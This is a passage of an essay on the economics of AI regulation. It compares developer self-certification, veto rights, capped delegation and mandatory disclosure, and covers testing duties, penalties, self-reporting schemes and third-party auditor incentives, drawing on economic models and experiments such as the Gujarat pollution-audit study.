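So far nobody has been able to verify what the developer says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, a second class of models in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the law makes the developer hand over everything relevant, and that checking it costs c, measured in the same units as the other losses. The regulator then learns x, chooses x, and loses only c. Disclosure therefore beats delegation whenever

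c < b²

With a bias of 0.05, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.0025, which is 3 per cent of the loss from deciding with no information. With a bias of 0.2, the limit rises to 0.04, or 48 per cent. With a bias of 0.3, deciding with no information is better than delegating, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than the full loss of 0.083.

Higher stakes also make an assessor more worthwhile. If a wrong decision does K times as much harm, the condition becomes c < Kb², because the assessor's fee does not rise in proportion to the harm. With a bias of 0.05 and a K of $10 billion, it would be worth paying up to $25 million to check. A developer might therefore reasonably certify its own spelling checker but not its own biology model, even if its bias is the same for both.

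Checking may also be imperfect, since developers cannot write down everything they know. Suppose an outside assessor who has studied all the evidence is still typically wrong by e. Disclosure then wins if

c + e² < b²

If checking is free, this reduces to e < b, so the assessor's typical error must be smaller than the developer's bias. An assessor who is typically off by 0.1 does worse than a developer with a bias of 0.05, even if the assessment is free. If the developer's bias is 0.2, the same assessor is worth up to 0.03. Both the assessor and the developer would rely on the developer's evidence, so errors in it don't affect the comparison unless the assessor can correct them.

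People who accept this analysis can still disagree about self-certification, but only about how large the bias is, how much checking costs and how much an outsider would miss. These numbers cannot be derived from economic theory. The record of firms that have assessed themselves is evidence about the size of the bias, and the available inspection methods determine the cost of checking and how much an outsider would miss.

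### Keeping a veto

Dessein finds that a principal who keeps a veto is typically worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For AI, the veto would be a compromise in which the developer proposes a release and the regulator, as principal, accepts or blocks it.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, explain why a veto combines the defects of the two alternatives. When a regulator asks the developer for information and then decides, it learns little, but its decisions are right on average. When it delegates the decision, the developer uses all the information but is too permissive. Under a veto, information is lost and decisions are still too permissive. Suppose the developer always wants a release level 0.2 higher than the regulator would choose, and a blocked model stays inside the company, at level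 0. If a model merits 0.1, the developer wants 0.3. A regulator that knew the model's merit would block that release, because 0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.3 is. The developer therefore makes a proposal that would also suit a safer model, so that the regulator cannot tell which of the two it is judging.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer study a doctor who earns more by treating more and a patient who can refuse treatment. The doctor misrepresents the illness to avoid a refusal, and the lost information can harm the patient more than the overtreatment does.

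In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, however, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters low-quality proposals and these would otherwise be common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute the disagreement with Dessein to different assumptions about how likely each state of the world is. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, shows that a principal who can choose what happens after a refusal can use a veto to achieve any result achievable without payments. A legislature that gives an agency power to block releases should therefore think as hard about what happens to a blocked model as about the power itself. The model might stay inside the company, for instance, or go only to vetted customers.

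Dessein's result also depends on decisions that vary by degree. Many safety verdicts are yes or no, like the invented company's finding that its model was below the danger threshold. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies such decisions, with loan officers and journal referees as examples. When the expert's bias is small, the decision-maker follows every recommendation, so asking and delegating produce the same outcome. When the bias is large and the decision-maker would reject the project based on what it already knows, it does best to ignore the expert and reject. In both cases, the decision-maker loses nothing by keeping the final say.

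If the decision-maker has some information of its own, asking the informed party for a recommendation is strictly better than delegating the decision, because the decision-maker can combine the recommendation with what it knows. A government with classified knowledge of biological weapons is in this position. This seems to me the strongest objection to applying Dessein's result to AI, since self-certification usually concerns a yes-or-no verdict.

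### Delegation within limits

A regulator can also let the developer decide but rule out some choices. In the release example, the best such rule is a cap that lets the developer choose any release up to 1 − b. Ottaviani gives the public's loss as b² − 4b³/3 for biases up to 1/2. That is 0.0023 for a bias of 0.05, 0.029 for a bias of 0.2 and 0.054 for a bias of 0.3. At a bias of 0.3, unlimited delegation was worse than deciding in ignorance, but capped delegation is clearly better than both. The cap also makes disclosure harder to justify, since at a bias of 0.2 checking now has to cost less than 0.029 rather than 0.04. However, the regulator has to know the developer's bias to set the cap correctly.

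The price caps that Amador and Bagwell recommend for regulators who cannot use subsidies work in the same way. The firm is biased toward a higher price than the public wants. A firm with low costs may charge its monopoly price if that is below the cap, while a firm with high costs charges the cap. If the regulator wants every firm to stay in business, it sets the cap at the price where a firm with the highest possible cost just breaks even. Sometimes it should set a lower cap and accept that the firms with the highest costs will close.

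A price cap is easy to enforce because anyone can see the price. An AI regulator can likewise see who has access to a released model, and may be able to see which safeguards are switched on, so it could set limits on both. It could not enforce a limit on how dangerous a model is without a way to measure the danger.

Management-based regulation sets looser limits, requiring firms to plan how to achieve a public goal but letting them choose the means (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). More traditional rules prescribe either a technology, such as a particular filter, or a level of performance, such as a maximum amount of pollution. Under management-based rules, a food manufacturer instead works out where its own production could go wrong and writes a plan to prevent it. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach.

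Coglianese and Lazer use cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue that the approach can be effective. But it doesn't save governments work, because regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and it is often unclear what counts as good management. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe a government that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

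In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) think such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to produce gains large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Control and the incentive to find out

Developers have to work to acquire the knowledge that the release example assumes they have, and close control can weaken their incentive to do so. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a principal and an agent who can each put effort into investigating possible projects. If the principal has the final say and learns enough to use it, the agent's work is wasted. Giving the agent the right to decide makes the agent investigate harder, but the agent will sometimes choose projects that the principal would not have chosen.

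A simplified version with numbers shows how this can go wrong for a regulator. A developer and a regulator are both looking for a way to make the developer's model safe. The developer would choose a design worth 80 to the public, while the regulator would impose the best design for the public, worth 100, if it found it. The developer benefits from its effort only when the regulator fails, so suppose that the developer's chance of success equals the regulator's chance of failure.

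A regulator that stays out gets 80, because the developer always succeeds. A regulator that succeeds half the time gets 100 in those cases, which contributes 50 on average. In the other half, the developer succeeds only half the time, which adds 20. The total is 70, so this partial control is worse than none. But if the developer's favourite design were worth only 50 to the public, the same control would raise the public's gain from 50 to 62.5. Leaving the developer alone is again better only if the conflict of interest is small.

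The concern that firms will investigate less is an argument against overruling them, and only indirectly against making them disclose. An assessor who can read a developer's test results but cannot change its plans does not reduce the developer's reward for investigating. The concern applies again if the developer expects the results to be used against it. Aghion and Tirole find that agents may communicate less with a principal who has authority over them if the agents' objectives differ enough from the principal's, and may communicate more if the objectives are close.

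Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority who is poorly informed or overloaded will approve most proposals for fear of choosing something worse. So a statute can give an agency the final say over AI models while developers still make the decisions in practice.

### What people do in the laboratory

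Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested the choice between asking and delegating on 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager and a worker had to pick one of three projects. Only the worker knew which of four states they were in. The first number in each cell is the manager's payoff and the second is the worker's:

| State | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
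|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager and worker want the same project in the first three states and opposite ones in the fourth, so q measures how well their interests are aligned. The manager could either choose a project after hearing a message from the worker or let the worker choose, with or without excluding some projects. A manager who delegates should allow all three projects if q is above 0.7, only A and B if q is between about 0.52 and 0.7, and only A if q is lower. The experiment used one value of q from each range.

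| Alignment q | Best form of delegation | Managers kept the decision | Workers were open about a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | All three projects | 63% | 2% |
| 0.6 | A or B | 65% | 7% |
| 0.4 | A only | 71% | 12% |

Managers who delegated gave workers less freedom when interests were less aligned, as the theory predicts. But most managers preferred to make the decision themselves. When the only alternative was to delegate without restrictions, they did so in 85 per cent of cases when q was 0.6 and in 94 per cent when q was 0.4.

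This may have been reasonable. In the stage of the experiment that imposed each arrangement in turn, managers earned significantly more by asking than by delegating at a q of 0.6, with no significant difference at the other two values. This is consistent with theory, because in this game, unlike in the release example, some form of communication can beat every form of delegation. It requires the manager to respond somewhat unpredictably to the message that favours C, which makes the worker more careful about sending it. At a q of 0.4, though, managers would have earned more by ignoring workers and always choosing A.

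Workers almost always told the truth when their interests coincided with the manager's. In the fourth state, nearly all of them misled the manager, usually by pretending to be in state 2 or 3. Delegating did not protect the manager, because workers with a free choice took project C in at least three quarters of fourth-state cases, leaving the manager with 10. Restrictions did not provoke much resentment. When a manager had excluded C and the pair turned out to be in state 3, workers retaliated by choosing A in at most 10 per cent of cases.

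The participants played for about 20 to 26 euros, and their interests coincided in three states out of four, whereas the developer in the release example always wants a somewhat wider release. Dessein's assumption that the bias is known and constant is as much a simplification as the experiment's design. If an AI developer resembles the workers in the experiment, its reports will be reliable for most models but misleading for the few dangerous ones, and a regulator could not tell from a long run of honest reports whether the next one was reliable.

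## Why firms do not disclose enough unless they must

Other people can check a developer's test results, unlike its bare assurances. The developer can still keep the results to itself, but some economists have argued that this rarely benefits the developer, because buyers will assume that a seller who withholds results has something to hide. If they are right, the law has to forbid lying but need not require disclosure.

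### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a monopolist that sells apples in closed boxes. The seller may say nothing about how many apples a box holds, or say something vague but true, such as "at least three", but it may not lie. If it says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. If it says "at least six", they should expect exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it may as well state the exact number. Grossman credits Paul Milgrom with a game-theoretic version of the same argument.

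Suppose AI models come in five equally common safety levels, from 1 (the worst) to 5, and customers pay in proportion to the level they expect. Each developer knows its model's level and can prove it.

1. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect the average level, 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 would do better by publishing their results.
2. Customers would then know that a silent developer was at level 1, 2 or 3, and would expect 2. Developers at level 3 would publish.
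3. Only levels 1 and 2 would still be silent, with an average of 1.5, so developers at level 2 would publish.
4. Customers would now know that any silent developer was at level 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. It happens only if sellers cannot lie, checking their statements costs nothing, every seller knows its own quality, and buyers know that sellers know it.

If publishing is costly, some firms never disclose. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, assumes that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that publishing has a cost of c in the same units. Firms with a quality below 2c then stay silent, which means a fifth of them at a cost of 0.1 and all of them at 0.5. Publishing might hurt an AI developer by revealing a secret that helps its rivals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also raises the concern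 that openness about security practices could make them less effective.

Voluntary disclosure also depends on buyers having thought of the risk. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist whose product may have a harmful side effect that only some customers know to ask about. The firm is less likely to disclose when fewer customers know to ask.

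A more serious problem for AI is that buyers punish a developer's silence about a harm only if they expect to suffer that harm themselves. A company that uses a chatbot in its call centre loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen. The company therefore has little reason to pay less for a model whose developer says nothing about pathogens, even if it understands what the silence means.

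Grossman also argues that when a product's quality is too costly to describe or check, a seller who is sure of it can offer a full warranty, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less. For an AI developer, a full warranty would mean paying for all the harm its model does, and no company could keep that promise after a catastrophe.

### Firms that may have nothing to disclose

In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye found another gap in the argument. Some firms are silent because they have no evidence, and they cannot prove that they have none. A firm with bad evidence can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

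Smith's slides set out the model. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share p of firms have no evidence, and the rest know their quality exactly. Informed firms publish if their quality is above some cutoff T and stay silent otherwise. A firm exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so T has to equal the average quality of all silent firms:

T = [p × ½ + (1 − p) × T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

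The top line adds up the firms without evidence, whose average quality is ½, and the informed firms below the cutoff, whose average is T/2. The bottom line is the share of all firms that are silent. The solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p)

| Firms that hold evidence | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of all firms that are silent | Silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
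| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Buyers in this model are perfectly rational and judge quality correctly on average, but they cannot tell a silent firm that has no evidence from one that is withholding it. When half the firms hold evidence, a firm that knows its quality is 0.1 can stay silent and sell at 0.41. This lowers the price for firms that really have no evidence, which also sell at 0.41 although their average quality is 0.5. Even if 99 per cent of firms hold evidence, the worst 9 per cent of those can stay silent and be mistaken for the few that have none.

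An AI developer can often plausibly say that it ran no test, though how plausibly depends on the risk. Everyone assumes that a developer has measured how well its model writes code, since companies advertise such scores. Far fewer people would assume that it has run a trial with novices and microbiologists. So p is probably highest, and unravelling weakest, for expensive tests of unusual dangers. The company in the pathogen example can hide its other result even more easily, because publishing the 1.6 makes it look like an open company that ran one trial, and nobody can see that it ran two.

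Evidence from outsiders can lead some of these firms to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that managers who have kept quiet may disclose after investors learn bad news from another source, to prove that matters are not as bad as people fear. Suppose that half the firms hold evidence and an independent tester shows that a silent firm's quality is at most 0.5. If the firm stays silent, buyers will now estimate its quality at only 0.21. A firm that knows its quality is 0.3 will therefore publish, revealing that it had the evidence all along, while a firm at 0.1 will still say nothing.

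### How people interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the five-level version of the argument on 324 people, most of them students, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to a sender, who could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. Reporting was free and every sender knew the number, so neither publishing costs nor Dye's excuse could explain silence.

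When senders had a 4 or 5, they reported it more than 90 per cent of the time, and when they had a 3, more than 80 per cent. The rate fell to only 44.5 per cent for a 2, which the theory predicts they will always report, and to 11 per cent for a 1.

When the sender said nothing, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average, while the theory predicts a guess of 1. Senders did not behave exactly as the theory predicts either, but their overall disclosure rates imply that the true average behind a silence was below 1.9. Because the average guess was above 2, a sender with a 2 was right to stay silent. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average. Many of the same people played both roles, and they were too trusting as receivers despite their good judgment as senders.

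The error grew when the numbers ran from 1 to 10. Receivers then guessed 3.42 when the true average was 2.62.

It shrank when receivers learned the secret number after every round. Their average guess fell to 1.90, and senders eventually moved towards reporting everything except a 1. Feedback about the whole group worked much more slowly. Jin and colleagues doubt that full unravelling will occur where people get little direct feedback, such as when they buy a house or a car. Feedback on catastrophic AI risks would be even worse, because it might consist of a single accident.

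Professional buyers may do better than students. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which prices did unravel when bidders competed for items of undisclosed quality. But they also note that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades, and many foods carried no nutritional information, until the law required it.

### What companies say about AI

Companies' public statements about AI seem to fit the experiment better than the theory. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) studied form 8-K, on which listed American companies announce significant events to investors. It used a language model to classify 7,440 filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. The model classed 66.6 per cent as positive, 18.4 per cent as negative and 15.1 per cent as neutral, and the filings rarely mentioned safety.

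Companies may sign more deals than they suffer failures, so a surplus of good news doesn't prove that they held back bad news. Most of the companies were also small, and OpenAI and Anthropic, then private, filed nothing. However, the most common heading for these filings was a voluntary catch-all, and the theory of selective disclosure is about companies that choose what to announce.

The Transparency Index finds that AI developers disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Its explanation is that good evaluation results help sell a product. Developers publish lists of the risks they consider, but give little detail on whether their safeguards work.

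Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination in 85 per cent of cases, but misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, in only 15 per cent. This study also leaves out several leading developers because they were not listed. Saeri and colleagues note that a silent company may be managing a risk well in private. Outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that is doing nothing, which is the difficulty in Dye's model.

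Disclosure duties have produced better information about other risks. Strauss and colleagues judge that companies have reported cyber incidents much faster and in a more comparable form since the US securities regulator, the SEC, introduced a four-day deadline in 2023. A duty can also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their carbon emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

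Firms can do more than stay silent. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four practices that keep risk information from people who need it. The table illustrates them with the invented pathogen trial.

| Practice | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Influencing what research takes place, and how | Test the model only on novices, never on trained biologists |
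| Controlling who sees the results | Publish the 1.6 and leave out the 2.3 |
| Shaping how far people trust the evidence | Dismiss an outside team's bad result as amateurish |
| Avoiding or limiting recognition of the risk | Discuss the 2.3 only by telephone, so that no document mentions it |

Several of these reasons applied to the tobacco manufacturers, whose public statements contradicted their private research. Bommasani and colleagues note that the first American regulation came in 1966, twelve years after the 1954 statements, and required only a packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

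AI developers have unusual influence over research because they do so much of it themselves. *Smokescreen*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that they have also become less open about their results. A duty to disclose would address the second practice in the table, but it could make the first more attractive.

### Choosing not to look

Mandatory disclosure may discourage a firm from looking for risks, because it must publish whatever it finds. Polinsky and Shavell analyse this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), using a model in which firms do not initially know their products' risks but can pay to learn them.

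Suppose that in Dye's model disclosure is voluntary, half the firms have tested their products, and buyers value a silent firm at 0.41. A firm considering a test will publish a result above 0.41 and gain the difference. It will withhold a lower result and lose only the price of the test. On average the test raises the firm's value by 0.17, so it is worthwhile for any firm that can run it for less.

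Now suppose the law requires firms to publish all test results. Buyers no longer suspect an untested firm of hiding anything, so they value it at 0.5. A firm that tests must reveal its quality, which is also 0.5 on average. Since firms gain nothing on average by testing, none will pay for a test, and they will have no results to disclose.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing still has some value to a firm that must disclose the results, because knowing its product's risk lets it set a better price. But testing is always worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and buyers no longer penalise it for having no result. If demand is linear, a firm under a disclosure duty gains exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so it will test too little.

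Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple rule for when each is better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that a disclosure duty is desirable for sellers because they spend too much on gathering information when they are free to stay silent. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that this result depends on buyers and sellers being equally ignorant at the start. If the seller already knows more, a duty no longer gives the best outcome, and the published version of their article finds that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers know more from the start, so Shavell's 1994 result does not apply to them.

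But the case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for dangerous AI than for ordinary products. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the public benefits from the additional tests only when the results are good, because firms hide the bad ones. Good results are useful if the main problem is that people are avoiding a product that is safer than they think. With a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the public most needs to know about the bad results.

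However, the firms in this model decide how carefully to make a product before they learn how risky it is, so a bad test result never leads them to make it safer. A real developer that finds a danger may add a safeguard without disclosing the danger. The more reliably developers do this, the more the public loses if a disclosure duty discourages them from testing.

Full liability would make the choice between the two regimes unimportant. Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms always compensated their customers, customers would not need to know the risk, and prices would reflect whatever the firm had learned. But this, like liability in general, works only if firms can pay.

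### Adding a duty to test

Lawmakers could answer the objection by making firms test as well as disclose, as laws on medicines and chemicals do. Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experiments among their policy options for AI. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should make them disclose all of it. But they leave such control out of their model because a regulator does not know what a test costs each firm.

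Suppose that a test result is worth $10 million to society, including $5 million to the developer, and that the test would cost three developers $4 million, $7 million and $15 million respectively. Under a disclosure duty alone, only the first developer will test, because the other two would spend more than they gain. A duty to test would make all three test. Society would gain $3 million from the second developer's test but lose $5 million on the third's, leaving it $2 million worse off than under the disclosure duty alone.

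If the result is worth $20 million, the first two developers will test without being told to, and requiring the third to test adds another $5 million in value. Compulsory tests are therefore easiest to justify when a result is worth more than the most expensive test costs. That is plausible for the gravest risks, and developers have little financial reason to run such tests if most of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers.

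The regulator also has to specify the test, which requires some of the knowledge it lacks. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they do not have to test them with a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they do not have to find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

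The two ratios in the pathogen example came from different ways of prompting the model. If a rule had prescribed the method that produced the 1.6, the developer could have complied by using that method alone. A broader rule, such as "test for all serious dangers", would avoid this problem but let the developer decide what counts as enough testing.

Heavier penalties for silence do not reliably make firms disclose more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are caught withholding their estimate of the value of what they sold. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, can make sellers disclose less often. This is likely because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way.

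Penalizing a firm for silence also requires proof that it knew something it did not disclose. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes prove this, because it can compel testimony and documents, which a private auditor cannot do. A duty to run a specified test is simpler to enforce because a missing result is itself a violation, whatever the firm knew.

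## How a disclosure duty is made to yield true information

Requiring a firm to report does not guarantee that its report is true. Suppose the law requires the company in the pathogen example to file the results of all its trials. The company could file the 1.6 result with full documentation and leave out the 2.3. The regulator would notice at once if the company filed nothing, but it might not notice that one result was missing.

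*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) illustrates how much firms can leave out. American law requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the agency offered to waive penalties for companies that came forward, they handed over 11,000 old studies they had never disclosed. Some companies blamed unclear rules.

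### Checks and penalties

A firm that cares only about money will report truthfully if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment

Suppose that hiding the 2.3 is worth $200 million to the company, because it can launch on schedule, and that the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out. To deter the company, the penalty must then exceed $2 billion. The threshold would be $400 million if the chance of detection were 50 per cent, and $20 billion if it were 1 per cent. If the company also lost its gain when caught, the threshold at 10 per cent would fall only to $1.8 billion.

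At $25,000 a day, the fine for one hidden study would take 219 years to reach $2 billion. AI statutes cap fines, so only better detection can make up the difference. If the cap were $250 million, the regulator would have to catch more than 80 per cent of concealments.

A firm caught breaking a disclosure duty can be fined, and Coglianese and colleagues point out that a firm which needs regular approvals may also fear that regulators will treat its future applications slowly and with suspicion. That fear is not always enough to make a firm disclose what it knows. The drug company Eli Lilly failed to tell American regulators about deaths overseas when it applied to sell Oraflex, which reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it.

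Regulators can sometimes get true reports without the expense of checking every one. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies agreements in which only one side sees the outcome and the other can learn it only through a costly audit, as when an investor has a claim on a firm's profits. Every report that the investor accepts without an audit must lead to the same payment, or the firm would always choose the one with the lowest payment. The best agreement therefore resembles an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays a fixed sum and nobody examines its books unless it says it cannot pay.

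A regulator could treat AI safeguards in the same way. Suppose full safeguards cost $20 million, and a developer may use cheaper ones if it pays $3 million for a check by an assessor the regulator appoints. A developer that accepts full safeguards needs no check, since it gains nothing by exaggerating the danger. If safeguards costing $10 million would be enough, the developer will ask for the check and save $7 million after paying for it. If it needs safeguards costing $18 million, it won't ask, because it would pay $3 million for the check to save $2 million on safeguards.

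This rule saves little work if nearly every developer says its model is safe. Townsend also shows that random checks can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule. A developer that falsely claims to need only the $10 million safeguards saves $10 million. If the regulator checks one such claim in five, a penalty above $50 million deters the lie. Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, which is optimistic for AI. If assessors miss half of the false claims they check, the penalty has to exceed $100 million.

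Lower penalties for firms that report themselves can save further effort. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, find two advantages in such schemes: the authorities need not track down people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. Suppose a company gains $200 million by hiding a trial, and the penalty is $2.2 billion with a 10 per cent chance of detection. Staying silent would then cost it $220 million on average, so it will confess if the penalty for doing so is $210 million, which is still more than it gained. The regulator can then concentrate on companies that have not confessed. It has to keep investigating, though, because companies would have no reason to confess if hiding a trial carried no risk of a penalty.

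A full amnesty like the Environmental Protection Agency's recovers old information but gives firms that expect another amnesty less reason to report on time.

### Why firms keep quiet together

A regulator often has to ask other firms in the same business to learn what one firm's report leaves out. Coglianese and colleagues explain that these firms tend to stay silent because the regulator can use what one firm reveals to write rules for the whole industry. Once a firm has revealed a hazard, or a cheap way to reduce it, nobody can take the information back.

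They describe the problem as a game between two firms. In this version, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B stays silent | B tells the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| A tells the regulator | 8, 0 | 4, 6 |

B does better by talking than by staying silent, whatever A does, perhaps because new rules would cost B less than A. If A foresees this, it will talk too, and get 4 instead of 0. But if B got only 9 when it alone talked, both firms could stay silent and get 10 each. The regulator could then get them to talk by adding 2 to B's payoff for talking. They might also talk if each merely suspected that the other was about to.

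In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays jointly opposed a ban on CFCs, propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson had less to lose than the others, because few of its sprays contained CFCs and it had developed a water-based alternative two decades earlier. It announced that it would stop using CFCs, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. An AI regulator could look for a developer in a similar position. A company that already screens requests about pathogens thoroughly would lose little by explaining what the screening costs and how well it works, and might gain if its rivals had to screen as thoroughly.

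Firms can also reveal the truth in what they tell other parties. In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration wanted to know whether tobacco companies manipulated the nicotine in cigarettes. Its laboratory ran hundreds of tests and learned nothing useful. The companies' patent applications were far more helpful, because in them the companies boasted of ways to control nicotine levels. Similarly, a developer that tells drug companies how well its model plans experiments would struggle to convince a regulator that the model knows little biology.

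Firms that share information with regulators risk retaliation from the rest of their industry. A former vice-president of a large American retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that competitors remembered when the firm had cooperated with regulators, and occasionally tried to hold up its building projects.

This is one reason Coglianese and colleagues favour informal contact and some confidentiality. A telephone call takes little effort and allows follow-up questions, and other firms need not learn who said what. At public hearings, regulators mostly hear what firms want them to hear. A regulator can also learn from informal conversations what to demand formally, which matters because firms rarely volunteer more than a subpoena covers. In return, the regulator can tell helpful firms about its plans early.

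The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who depend on a few friendly firms may adopt their views or write rules that suit them, and the secrecy that protects informants also hides favours. Coglianese and colleagues accept that the private dealings they recommend may look just like corruption. They suggest releasing records of private conversations after three to five years and auditing officials for abuses. They add that an agency must still justify its rules with evidence on the public record, so it has to confirm whatever it learns in private by more open means.

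Their evidence, mainly individual cases and interviews, shows that informal contact can work, but not how often it misleads regulators. AI regulators may find informal contact harder to use safely because there are few frontier developers. Rivals could easily guess who had talked, and a regulator that fell out with one or two companies would have few others to ask.

### When the firm chooses and pays its assessor

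Regulators can also make firms hire outside assessors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to do this since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports the results to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

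*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. It estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, costs about 40,000 rupees, so auditors probably often skipped measurements.

Working with the regulator, they tested a new system at 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010, while 240 others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

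1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

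Towards the end, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the legal maximum, and particulates are fine particles in smoke.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
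| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, only 7 per cent of auditors' particulate readings were above the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the colleges' readings. The new system made auditors much more honest, though not completely honest. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

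About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the project, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

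The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believe the readings were genuine. They also cannot say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. However, auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy began to affect their pay.

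Increasing inspections alone achieved less. In a report to their funder, Duflo and colleagues gave preliminary results from a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. They suggest that too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

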